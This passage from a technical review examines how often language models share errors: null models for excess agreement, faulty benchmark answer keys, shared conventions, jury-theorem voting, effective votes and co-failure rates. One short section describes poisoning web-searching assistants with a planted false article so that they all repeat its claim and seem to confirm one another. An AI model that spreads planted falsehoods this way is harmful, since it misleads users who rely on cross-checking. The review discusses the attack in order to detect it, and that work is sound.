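The tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Two models answer 1,000 four-option questions. Each gets 10 percent of the 500 easy questions wrong and 50 percent of the 500 hard ones. On each question, three quarters of both models' wrong answers go to the same tempting option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Otherwise the models answer independently. On average, they are both right on 530 questions and both wrong on 130, including 77 where they give the same wrong answer.

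| What the baseline allows for | Expected | Observed | Excess (0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among wrong options | Same answer on 33% of questions both miss | 59% | 0.39 |
| Each model's accuracy | Same answer on 52% of all questions | 61% | 0.18 |
| Accuracy and tempting options | Same wrong answer on 10% of questions either misses | 16% | 0.07 |
| Accuracy, tempting options and difficulty | Same wrong answer on 16% of questions either misses | 16% | 0 |

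The rows measure slightly different things, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, the same set of answers can show anything from a large excess of shared errors to none, depending on the row. The two models are alike only in which questions they tend to get wrong and which wrong options they tend to choose, and researchers disagree about whether that should count as sharing errors.

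The same problem arises with open numerical questions, which have no answer options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Removing the general trend linking errors to the size of the true answer left a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Faults in the answer key were not the main cause either, since the researchers flagged only 5.5 percent of questions as possible key errors and removing those questions changed the shared error little.

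The researchers also compared repeated answers from the same model. After they subtracted that model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Averaging many answers from one model therefore cancels its random variation but not its average error on the question. Adding other models helps only partly, because they tend to err on the same questions in the same direction.

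### How the verdict depends on the null model and the panel

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined the data from HELM and Hugging Face. They use "monoculture" to mean models agreeing more than they should. Garg also co-authored the original study by Kim and colleagues.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The probability that model j is right on item i is:

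Pr(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the language model's ability, dᵢ sets how easy the item is, and aᵢ sets how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option counted as a separate item, and a language model was "right" about a wrong option if it didn't choose it. The statistical model could therefore account for tempting options as well as hard questions. The researchers subtracted the predicted probabilities from the language models' actual results and measured how strongly the differences correlated between language models.

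With the same difficulty for every item, the correlations were slightly higher than under the baselines of Kim and Goel. When difficulty could vary, the correlations fell sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Estimating difficulty from the models' own answers removes what those answers have in common, which tends to push the remaining correlations slightly below zero. A small negative value therefore does not mean that models share fewer errors than expected.

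The earlier studies may have mistaken difficulty for shared error. A second experiment suggests instead that the measured excess agreement depends on which models are included. Jo and colleagues fitted the same null model to OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess agreement, although these models probably share much of their design and training. As they added models from other developers, the excess among the OpenAI models reappeared.

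This happens because the method estimates how hard each question is from the panel's own answers. If all the models in a panel fail a question because of the same flaw, the method treats the question as hard, and the flaw doesn't show up in the results. It can show up only if the panel includes models without the flaw. The same effect appeared with simple programs that predict whether someone earns over $50,000. Forty programs of one type showed little excess agreement when tested alone, and more when other types were added to the panel. Excess agreement is therefore hardest to detect when all the available models are alike.

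Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null model can account for any agreement between language models. Their proof gives each question a hidden label that lists exactly which models will get it right. Once the label is known, the answers have no remaining correlation, but the label has only redescribed the data. In practice, when the researchers allowed language models to have up to 64 separate kinds of ability, the leftover correlations shrank towards zero.

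Jo and colleagues then looked for patterns that might decide between the two readings. When they allowed for two kinds of ability, the HELM models still fell roughly along a single line from weak to strong. Independent models of varying skill would produce this pattern, but it could also mean that the models were too alike for any other pattern to show. They conclude that HELM can't settle the question.

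The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had made the models and how, and did not follow accuracy or subject. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture. That conclusion also depends on their judgement that shared difficulty is a normal reason for models to agree, while shared origin is part of the problem. Someone who saw shared origin as normal would find less agreement to explain.

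Comparing models with people avoids having to specify a null model, but the comparison is fair only if people do the same task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range, however, comes from earlier research on crowds.

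We may also learn little about the models from the 0.77 correlation. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, both forecasters' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities independently, with an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happen. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.86 even though the forecasters share no information. Human forecasts on the same questions would show whether 0.77 is unusual.

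### What a report of excess agreement should state

Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers justify their choice of models, questions and null models, repeat the analysis under each reasonable null, and investigate any differences. The studies above suggest what a reader needs in order to check the result:

- *The raw counts.* A reader needs the number of questions that both models got wrong and the number on which they gave the same wrong answer. A rate of 50 percent means little if it comes from 12 questions.
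- *What the null model treats as normal.* The report should give the formula and say whether it allows for accuracy, letter preference, tempting options and difficulty. It should also explain why each belongs in the baseline or outside it. If the result disappears under another reasonable choice, the reader should see both figures.
- *Who is in the panel.* The report should list the models and their known relationships, and show whether the result survives without near-duplicates or any single model. If the baseline comes from the panel's own answers, the report should also show what happens when the panel becomes more varied.
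- *The condition of the questions.* Every model can seem to share an error when the key is wrong, so the report should say who checked the key, how many questions they removed, and whether anyone shuffled the options.
- *How uncertain the estimate is.* Thirty-eight models make 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the pairs are not 703 separate pieces of evidence. Tieman and Markou estimated uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs.
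- *How often the models gave the same wrong answer overall.* Excess agreement is only part of what a supervisor has to worry about.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that shows how the overall rate and the excess fit together. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they will both accept the same false claim at the rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

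In the earlier example, with error rates of 10 and 5 percent, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the shared error rate from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent. But a lower correlation does not guarantee fewer shared errors. When the researchers read judgements from the models' internal activity instead of their text answers, shared acceptance of false claims fell from 13.3 to 9.1 percent because the internal readings were more accurate, even though the correlation rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28.

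## Finding out why the models agreed on a wrong answer

Statistics on shared errors summarize many questions, so they cannot explain why models agreed on a wrong answer to any one of them. None of 71 models in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* gave the keyed answer to one question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The question describes a law that makes first-time candidates collect five times as many signatures as people who have run for office before, and asks how a court would probably rule on it. The keyed answer is D, but five of the six models whose answers the page displays chose B.

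Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Some of the 71 were small, early models, and if even ten of them had guessed at random, the chance that none would choose D would be 6 percent. Something steered the models away from D, but the vote doesn't show what. Legal texts might often oversimplify the point, B might be unusually tempting, or the answer key might be wrong. Checking the key first makes sense, because if it is wrong there may be no model error to explain.

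### Checking the answer key

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 models did. Six of those seven questions turned out to have a wrong answer key or more than one correct option.

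Bradley believed that such faults were exceptional and that most keys were right, but he does not report an audit of the other 153 questions. Across questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer was spread roughly evenly from 23 percent, his estimate for random choice, to 100 percent. An even spread would mean that this share was at least 80 percent on about 40 of the 160 questions. The seven he discusses are the most extreme of these.

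Answer keys are usually far more reliable than a rate of six faults in seven would suggest. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites estimates that an average of at least 3.3 percent of keyed answers are wrong across ten common machine-learning test sets, and that 6.5 percent of MMLU questions contain errors. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, wrong keys limit scores on the test ArabicMMLU to about 96 percent.

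Some tests' answer keys are much worse. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated audit flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers (27 percent) in MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed.

Bayes' rule explains how a small share of faulty keys can produce a large share of apparent shared errors. When the key is wrong and every model knows the right answer, the key marks every model wrong. Unanimous "errors" are therefore common on questions with faulty keys and rare on sound ones. Suppose f is the share of questions with a faulty key, u₁ is the chance of a unanimous "error" on those questions, and u₀ is the chance on sound ones. The share of unanimous "errors" that come from faulty keys is:

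f × u₁ / (f × u₁ + (1 − f) × u₀)

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 30 have a wrong answer key. If the models are unanimously right on 60 percent of questions and unanimously wrong on 2 percent, scoring will produce 18 apparent shared errors that are really correct answers and about 19 real ones. If better models are unanimously right on 90 percent and unanimously wrong on 0.5 percent, the numbers become 27 and about 5, so faulty keys account for 85 percent of the apparent errors. As models improve, a test with an uncorrected key therefore becomes a worse source of examples of shared error. Real errors make up a larger share when the models are closely related, because such models are more often wrong together.

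Nananukul and Kejriwal's results fit this pattern. They gave 12 models 3,076 medical questions, and every model got the same 107 wrong. On 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the answer keys for the 107 questions and for two comparison groups.

| Audit result | All 12 models wrong | Four leading models disagreed | All 12 models right |
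|---|---|---|---|
| Questions audited | 107 | 445 | 60 |
| Key wrong or outdated | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Another answer also defensible | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| Question ambiguous | 24 | 39 | 0 |
| Total with a fault | 65 (61%) | 60 (13%) | 0 |

The auditor is itself a language model, so it may have made the same mistakes as the panel and attributed them to errors in the answer key. In 45 cases its answer matched the panel's. No clinician has reviewed the flagged questions, and the researchers say only that they warrant review. If the audit is right, at least eight models agreed on a wrong answer to each of 35 questions with no known fault, which make up 1.1 percent of the test.

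The faults also depend on the kind of question. Of the 107 questions, 42 came from PubMedQA, which makes up only a sixth of the test and asks whether the abstract of a medical study supports a claim. One of them asks whether the Barthel index, a score for how well a patient manages daily activities, is *alone* an adequate measure of recovery from a stroke. The answer key gives "yes", but all 12 models answered "no". Only 12 of the questions came from the US licensing exam, although it is the largest set. Its questions have more clear-cut answers.

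A larger panel of models gave an even more lopsided result. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found 27 items, out of 20,986, on which all 108 of their text-generating models rejected the keyed answer. They inspected each item and judged that 22 had a wrong key and the other five were a matter of taste. However, most of the 27 items asked which of two responses was better, rather than asking a factual question, and the key often favored a short response even when it was useless. For one recipe request, the favored response described the dish in a sentence and gave no recipe.

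### Telling a faulty key from a hard question

Land and Bikel also developed a way to find answer keys that may be wrong when the models do not all agree. Strong models should match the key more often than weak ones on a sound question, so the researchers looked for questions where weak models matched it more often. GPT-5.4 classified the key as wrong for 95 percent of the 200 questions with the clearest reversal.

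The method needs a large panel. With all 114 models, 98 percent of the top 100 items had a wrong key, but with seven models only 71 percent did. The method can also mistake a hard question for a faulty one. On six GPQA Diamond questions, weak models seemed to guess while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong option, and a wrong key produces the same pattern. Land and Bikel classed these six as false alarms only because they assumed all the GPQA keys were correct.

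A reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the panel. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test about the contents of long documents, began by checking questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly according to the answer key. It kept the key's answers to about 95 counting and listing questions because it could not prove that those answers were wrong.

Tracing a question to its origin can quickly show whether its answer key is wrong. In an example from Land and Bikel, a question asks how far prey dropped by a hawk travels along its curved path. The correct answer is 209.1 meters, but the key became 198.7 meters when the makers of MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question. A later test, JudgeBench, copied the error. Another inherited question asks how many apples two neighbors eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key is 150, and the correct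 answer, 240, is not among the options.

Reviewing only the answers marked wrong misses mistakes that the models share with the answer key, because those answers are marked correct. *Jais 3* acknowledges that its audit could not detect faults in questions that every selected model got right. The risk is greater when a language model helped to produce the key, as with MedCalc, where GPT-4 may have confused hemoglobin with albumin in one case. If every model on a panel had made the same mistake, they would all have been marked correct.

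### Shared conventions

Sometimes the answer key is right but the models have answered in a different form or under a different assumption. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu examined all six science questions that a four-model panel unanimously got "wrong". Two were grading artefacts. In one, the models gave two pH values in a phrase where the key separated them with a semicolon. In the other, they answered "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". Excluding these two lowers the rate of shared errors from 3.0 to 2.0 percent.

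Liu attributes the other four to a convention or shortcut that the models had in common:

- *Energy of formation.* This is the mismatch of units described earlier.
- *A distant absorption line.* All four models connected the line with the well-known 21-centimeter line of hydrogen and answered accordingly. The key was "cold atomic interstellar medium".
- *A particle accelerator.* The models calculated that a proton would make 2,500 revolutions, and the key had 3,536.
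- *A fluorinated compound.* The models identified the product but left out the labels that describe its three-dimensional arrangement.

Even this may overstate the number of real mistakes. The energy answers are equivalent, and the chemical answer is incomplete but otherwise correct. The hydrogen case is hard to judge because Liu does not quote the models' answers. The 21-centimeter line comes from atomic hydrogen and usually indicates cold gas when it appears in absorption, so the models were at least close to the keyed answer. The accelerator question is the clearest case of a shared wrong result. The keyed answer is √2 times the models' answer, so one different assumption, perhaps about the phase at which the protons gain energy, could explain the difference.

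The paper's description of its grading adds to the doubt. According to the paper, the software compared option letters on this test, but comparing letters could not have produced the two artefacts, so the models apparently answered in free text.

When models share a convention that the key doesn't use, their answer often differs from the key in a simple way, such as a change of units, a constant factor or a missing detail. Stating the key's convention in the question tests for this. If the models give the keyed answer when asked for kilojoules per gram, they can do the chemistry and had answered in different units.

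Ambiguous wording can have the same effect. In one question that Land and Bikel reviewed, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and each later hour costs "twice" as much. The answer key gives $75, which counts each later hour at $30. Most models, including every leading reasoning model, doubled the price again for the third paid hour and answered $105. Land and Bikel find that reading more natural. The models' agreement shows only that they read the sentence the same way.

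### Misleading cues

In the fat necrosis case, the evidence that the biopsy misled the models came from their own explanations. A better test would be to remove the biopsy from the question and ask again. If the models then move towards the right answer, the biopsy caused the error.

One of Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions would suit this test. A man has bright red blood in his stool after drinking too much and vomiting all night. The keyed answer is C, but all 12 models chose B. The drinking and vomiting may have suggested a familiar diagnosis that does not fit the rest of the case, or the key may be wrong. Removing those details would help show which explanation is right, provided the keyed answer still fits the edited question. If the models still choose B when nothing in the text points to it, a clinician should recheck the key.

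### False claims in training text

Models trained on the same web pages may learn the same falsehoods from them. This explanation is difficult to confirm because many developers do not publish their training data. None of the studies discussed here traced a unanimous wrong answer to particular training documents.

The evidence for any one question is therefore likely to be circumstantial. If the models learned a falsehood in training, they should still repeat it when the question is reworded and when the answer options are removed. Models from several developers should make the same error, and a web search should find people stating the falsehood as fact. The evidence is stronger if a model with published training data makes the error and the claim appears often in that data.

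Models can also arrive at the same wrong answer without having read it anywhere. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at MATH, a set of mathematics problems without multiple-choice options. On 53 percent of the problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. For most of these answers, a shared calculation error or misreading of the problem is a more plausible explanation than a popular misconception.

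### Tempting options and favorite letters

To test how options influence a model, Bradley took nine reading-comprehension questions with three options each, hid the passage that contained the answer, and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99 percent of the time. When he then showed the model only the options, it still strongly favored some of them.

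The model's choices were spread much more evenly across positions than across options, so what an option said mattered more than where it appeared in the list. The test used only nine questions, so it shows that such preferences exist but not how common they are.

Other models also rely heavily on the options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from 2,576 of their medical questions, average accuracy fell from 82 to 51 percent. A model that makes an error on a multiple-choice test may therefore not make it when a user asks the same thing in conversation. The drop doesn't measure how often an option misled a model, since a question can be harder or less precise without its options.

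Two changes to a flagged question can show whether the answer options caused the error. The first is to shuffle the options. If the votes stay on the same letter, the models are biased toward that position. If the votes move with the text, something about the option itself leads the models to choose it. The second change is to remove the options. If the models still give the same wrong answer, the options did not cause the error.

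Denisov-Blanch and colleagues went further and removed all the content from the choice. They gave five models 10,000 prompts, each containing 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was right, but some of the models still tended to choose the same letter as each other. Agreement reached 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. For two models that use each letter equally often, this would mean choosing the same one 51 percent of the time, instead of the 25 percent expected by chance.

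Cohen's kappa corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a general tendency to pick C would not produce this result. The models must have responded similarly to individual strings. The researchers conclude that models share built-in tendencies as well as knowledge, and the experiment is good evidence that models can agree without any shared facts.

The paper does not identify those tendencies, though, or show whether they come from the models' architecture or their training. Some could be trivial, such as copying a capital A, B, C or D that appears in the string. About three quarters of the strings would contain one of those letters if the characters were drawn evenly from those on a standard keyboard. The figure of 0.35 is also the highest among ten pairs of models, some from the same developer. It is weak evidence of how often models will share an error on a real question,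 which has a meaning they can respond to.

### Common origins

Models may also make the same mistake because they have the same developer, build on the same base model or learned from each other's output. The regressions described earlier linked a common developer or architecture to somewhat more agreement on wrong answers. Bradley found that Anthropic's models made similar errors to one another, as did most of Meta's Llama models. But related models don't always make similar errors. Llama 3 70B Instruct differed from all the other models, including its own base version.

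In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta write multiple-choice questions about things that do not exist and mark one option in each as correct. An example in the paper is a question about which two particles take part in the fictional "Peterson interaction". The same 13 models then answered all the questions, with the options shuffled, to test how well they could predict each other's choices.

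The models matched the invented key on 54 percent of the questions they answered, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. In another version, the question writer first wrote a paragraph about the invented concept. The answering models matched the key 86 percent of the time in that version, although they never saw the paragraph.

Some of this agreement came from clues in the options. Most question writers made the correct option the longest in over half of their paragraph-based questions. The researchers guessed the answers to 340 questions themselves and matched the key on 35 percent of the direct questions and 55 percent of the paragraph-based ones. The models did much better, so they were probably using clues the researchers missed.

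Older models could not do this. GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, performed close to chance, while much smaller but newer models from Mistral and Meta did well even before any training as chatbots. So neither size nor chatbot training can explain the result. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that newer models learn from much larger collections of text that overlap heavily. They also suggest that some models may have learned from others' output, but they did not test either idea by changing what a model was trained on. Memorized text cannot be the full explanation, because web searches for more than 90 percent of the invented concepts found nothing relevant.

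The experiment shows that one model can often predict what another will make up, which suggests that a second model is a poor check on a fabricated claim. It does not show that the two would share a false belief about something real, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Models often recognized the paragraphs as fictional when asked directly, but were much less likely to choose an option saying the concept did not exist. If a panel agrees on an answer about something unfamiliar, it is worth asking separately whether the thing exists.

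To test whether an error has a common origin, a reviewer can compare related models with unrelated ones. An error that appears in a base model and every model built on it, but not in unrelated models, probably came from the base model. If a newer model learned the error from an older one's output, the older model should make it too.

When one model matches the answer key and all the others reject it, that model may have memorized a mistake in the key, so disagreeing with the rest does not always show independence. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with suspected wrong keys 78 percent of the time on tests that ask which response is better, compared with 38 percent for similar models. It may have seen those test items during training, but the developer has not released the data that would confirm this.

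### The same document

Models that read the same document can all repeat its errors, even if they were trained differently. The shared report in the radiology study may have had this effect, but the study flagged too few questions to tell. The reviewer can more easily test for it on a particular question by asking the models again without the document, or with a corrected version. If the wrong answer disappears, the document was responsible.

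Assistants that search the web may be exposed to the same problem, since several of them can find the same page. Anyone who planted a convincing false article could then cause them all to repeat its claim, and a user who consulted a second assistant would see what looked like independent confirmation. Turning off web search shows whether the models make the claim without it. With search on, the reviewer should follow the links each assistant cites. If they all lead back to one article, or to copies of it, the assistants' agreement counts as only one piece of evidence.

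## Estimating how much a unanimous vote is worth

A unanimous vote from most panels is stronger evidence than one model's answer, but weaker than the same number of independent answers. To estimate its strength, a supervisor needs to know how strong the evidence would be if the models' errors were independent, and how much weaker it is with real models.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out the case in which voters are right or wrong independently of each other. His theorem assumes that they choose between two options by majority vote and that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Under those conditions, a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

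If each voter is right 68 percent of the time, a majority of three will be right 76 percent of the time, a majority of five 81 percent and a majority of nine 87 percent. A unanimous vote is much stronger evidence. All nine voters will be right with probability 0.68⁹, or 0.0311, and all nine will be wrong with probability 0.32⁹, or 0.000035. The chance that a unanimous answer is right is therefore:

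0.68⁹ / (0.68⁹ + 0.32⁹) = 0.9989

About one unanimous vote in 885 would be wrong. Each extra voter who agrees multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. Votes would be unanimous on only about 3 percent of questions.

Independence can fail even if the voters never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* says that votes are correlated when they have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or shared conditions like a noisy room. For language models, these causes include overlapping training text and misleading details in the question.

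Suppose that nine voters are each right 80 percent of the time on four fifths of questions, but only 20 percent of the time on the other fifth, which contain a misleading detail. Their average accuracy is 68 percent, and they answer each question independently. Yet their unanimous votes are right only 80 percent of the time, because nearly all the unanimous votes on misleading questions are wrong. Adding voters doesn't help, since a bigger group is even more likely to get the misleading questions wrong.

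The encyclopedia entry describes a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, that voters are independent and that each is right more than half the time. Voters may be independent once we account for everything that influences them all, but on some questions those shared influences will be misleading, and each voter will then be right less than half the time.

### A precedent from software

Engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. Some proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately, running them together and using the majority's output. They assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defense system, and the researchers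 ran each program on a million random test cases.

Twenty-three of the programs passed more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson's null model treated every test as equally hard, so differences in difficulty could account for some of the excess. They stressed that they had tested only one application and that voting might still be useful.

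In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and reached a similar result. They found 429 tests that at least two of their 48 programs failed, compared with 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs checked the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting did reduce failures, from an average of 387 in the million tests for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. Some groups of three still failed on 419 tests, because at least two of their members had the same fault.

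The gain can be smaller when the individual programs are less reliable. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs in the group, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the gain expected from independent failures.

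### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of loss. Interviewing five members of one household reveals less about a city than interviewing five strangers, because members of a household tend to resemble each other. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent voters whose average would be as precise as that of the actual panel. For k voters with a mean error correlation of φ, it is:

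effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

To find φ, a researcher marks each model right or wrong on every question, calculates the correlation between each pair of models' errors, and averages the correlations. A panel of nine models is worth nine votes if φ is 0 and one vote if φ is 1.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by k. When the votes correlate, the variance is (1 + (k − 1)φ) times that, as if there were fewer independent voters.

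*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine language models and found a φ of 0.391. The panel's effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The table shows the results for other panel sizes with the same φ.

| Models in the panel | Effective votes if φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 20 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
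| No limit | 2.56 |

As k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ, so a panel like this can never be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. The first five models provide 90 percent of the effective votes that all nine do. New models could raise the limit only if their errors were less correlated with those of the others.

### Nine judges and 1,000 items

Kohli had nine models judge whether the first sentence in a pair entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. Two models each came from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each of the 1,000 items also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common one as correct. By that standard, the models were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the items.

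The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8 percent. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and they scored about 94 percent. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the real panel's score by only 0.2 points.

Using models from different companies didn't prevent shared errors. The three pairs with the highest error correlations each combined models from two companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference to the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.94.

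All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had been independent and equally accurate on every item, they would all have been right on about 30 and all wrong on fewer than one.

Kohli tabulates accuracy by the entropy of the vote. Most entropy levels correspond to only one split of the nine votes, so the table also shows accuracy at each margin. It leaves out the 111 items on which the votes went to all three labels.

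| Vote | Items | Majority right | Majority right if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Unanimous answers were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent when at least one judge disagreed. But a unanimous vote should have been almost certain to be right, so even 90.9 percent is low.

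The judges voted unanimously on 319 items and were all correct on 290, so they must have agreed on a wrong label for the other 29. If the 319 items are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate of unanimous votes is about 6 to 13 percent. With a threshold of M ≥ 0.8, wrong votes of 8–1 also count as high-consensus incorrect answers. There were about 38 of those, for a total of about 67, or 6.7 percent of all items.

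Two independent voters who are each right 68 percent of the time, and who choose at random between the two wrong labels when they err, will be right 90 percent of the time when they agree. This is about as often as Kohli's nine judges. If all the voters' errors fell on the same wrong label, it would take three voters to do as well.

The match with 2.18 effective votes is partly luck, because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the reliability of a unanimous vote. The nine voters in the earlier example with misleading questions have a φ of 0.26, so they are worth 2.9 votes, more than Kohli's panel. Yet their unanimous answers were right only 80 percent of the time.

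### What "wrong" means in Kohli's study

In this study, a "wrong" answer is one that differs from the most common human answer, and people disagree about many of the items. The items and labels come from Nie, Zhou and Bansal's *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). For two of their three sets, including the one behind Kohli's main results, they chose items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. When they collected 100 new labels per item, the majority label changed on 32 percent of the items in the set behind those results.

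In one example from the other disputed set, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the question is whether the person "is falling to safety". Fifty people said this followed, and fifty said it might or might not be true. A unanimous panel that disagrees with the answer key here has not clearly made a mistake, whichever of the two labels the key uses.

Kohli drew equal shares of items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the high group and 5 from the low one. On average, 35 percent of people had chosen the panel's answer on those 51 items. The 9.1 percent error rate for unanimous votes is therefore probably higher than the rate for questions with clear answers.

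Human disagreement explains little of the correlation between judges. On 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. It was worth 2.48 on a set of items that Nie and colleagues had not selected for disagreement, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers about which of two responses is better. Faulty answer keys may inflate the correlation on tests with fixed answers. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which reduced φ to 0.06. However, human disagreement may be a poor guide to which items are hard for models.

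By the same formula, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the set. That comparison favors people because the answer key is their majority answer, so an error that most of them share would count as correct.

### Why pairwise correlation misses joint failures

The effective number depends only on how pairs of models behave, which doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this using only three models. The table below illustrates the proof with two small panels that answer four yes-or-no questions.

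| Question | Models that are wrong in Panel 1 | Models that are wrong in Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, every model is wrong on two of the four questions, and every pair of models is wrong together on one question. Two independent models with 50 percent accuracy would also both be wrong on one question in four on average, so φ is 0 and the formula gives each panel three votes.

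The panels are nevertheless very different. The models in Panel 1 are never all wrong, and their one unanimous answer is right. Panel 2's only unanimous answer is on question 1, and it is wrong. The majority is right on one question in Panel 1 and on three in Panel 2, so Panel 2 has the better majority vote even though its unanimous vote is worse. An evaluator cannot see any of this from pairwise figures and has to count the questions on which all the models fail.

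The effective number can still help compare panels. In one of Chen's tests, repeated samples from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, while different models of similar accuracy had a correlation of 0.42. Three samples from the best model are therefore worth 1.15 independent votes, and three different models 1.63. In the experiment, the three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average. On a mathematics test where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

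### How often every model fails

The *co-failure rate* is the share of questions that every model in a panel gets wrong. It limits the accuracy of voting and of any other method that chooses among the models' answers. If all the models are wrong on the same 5 percent of questions, no such method can be right on more than 95 percent.

Chen measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without answer options, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2 percent.

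To see whether pairwise correlations would predict this, Chen assumed that each model has a hidden score on each question, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that a model is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. Chen then set the correlations between the models' scores to match how often pairs of models failed together. The predicted co-failure rate was 2.1 percent with one correlation for all pairs and 2.3 percent with a separate correlation for each pair. At those rates, all the models would have failed together on seven or eight questions, but they did so on more than twice as many.

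The result is sensitive to which correlation is used. The ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong marks was 0.53, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.78 between the hidden scores. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used 0.53 and predicted a co-failure rate of only 0.16 percent, which made the observed rate look 32 times too high.

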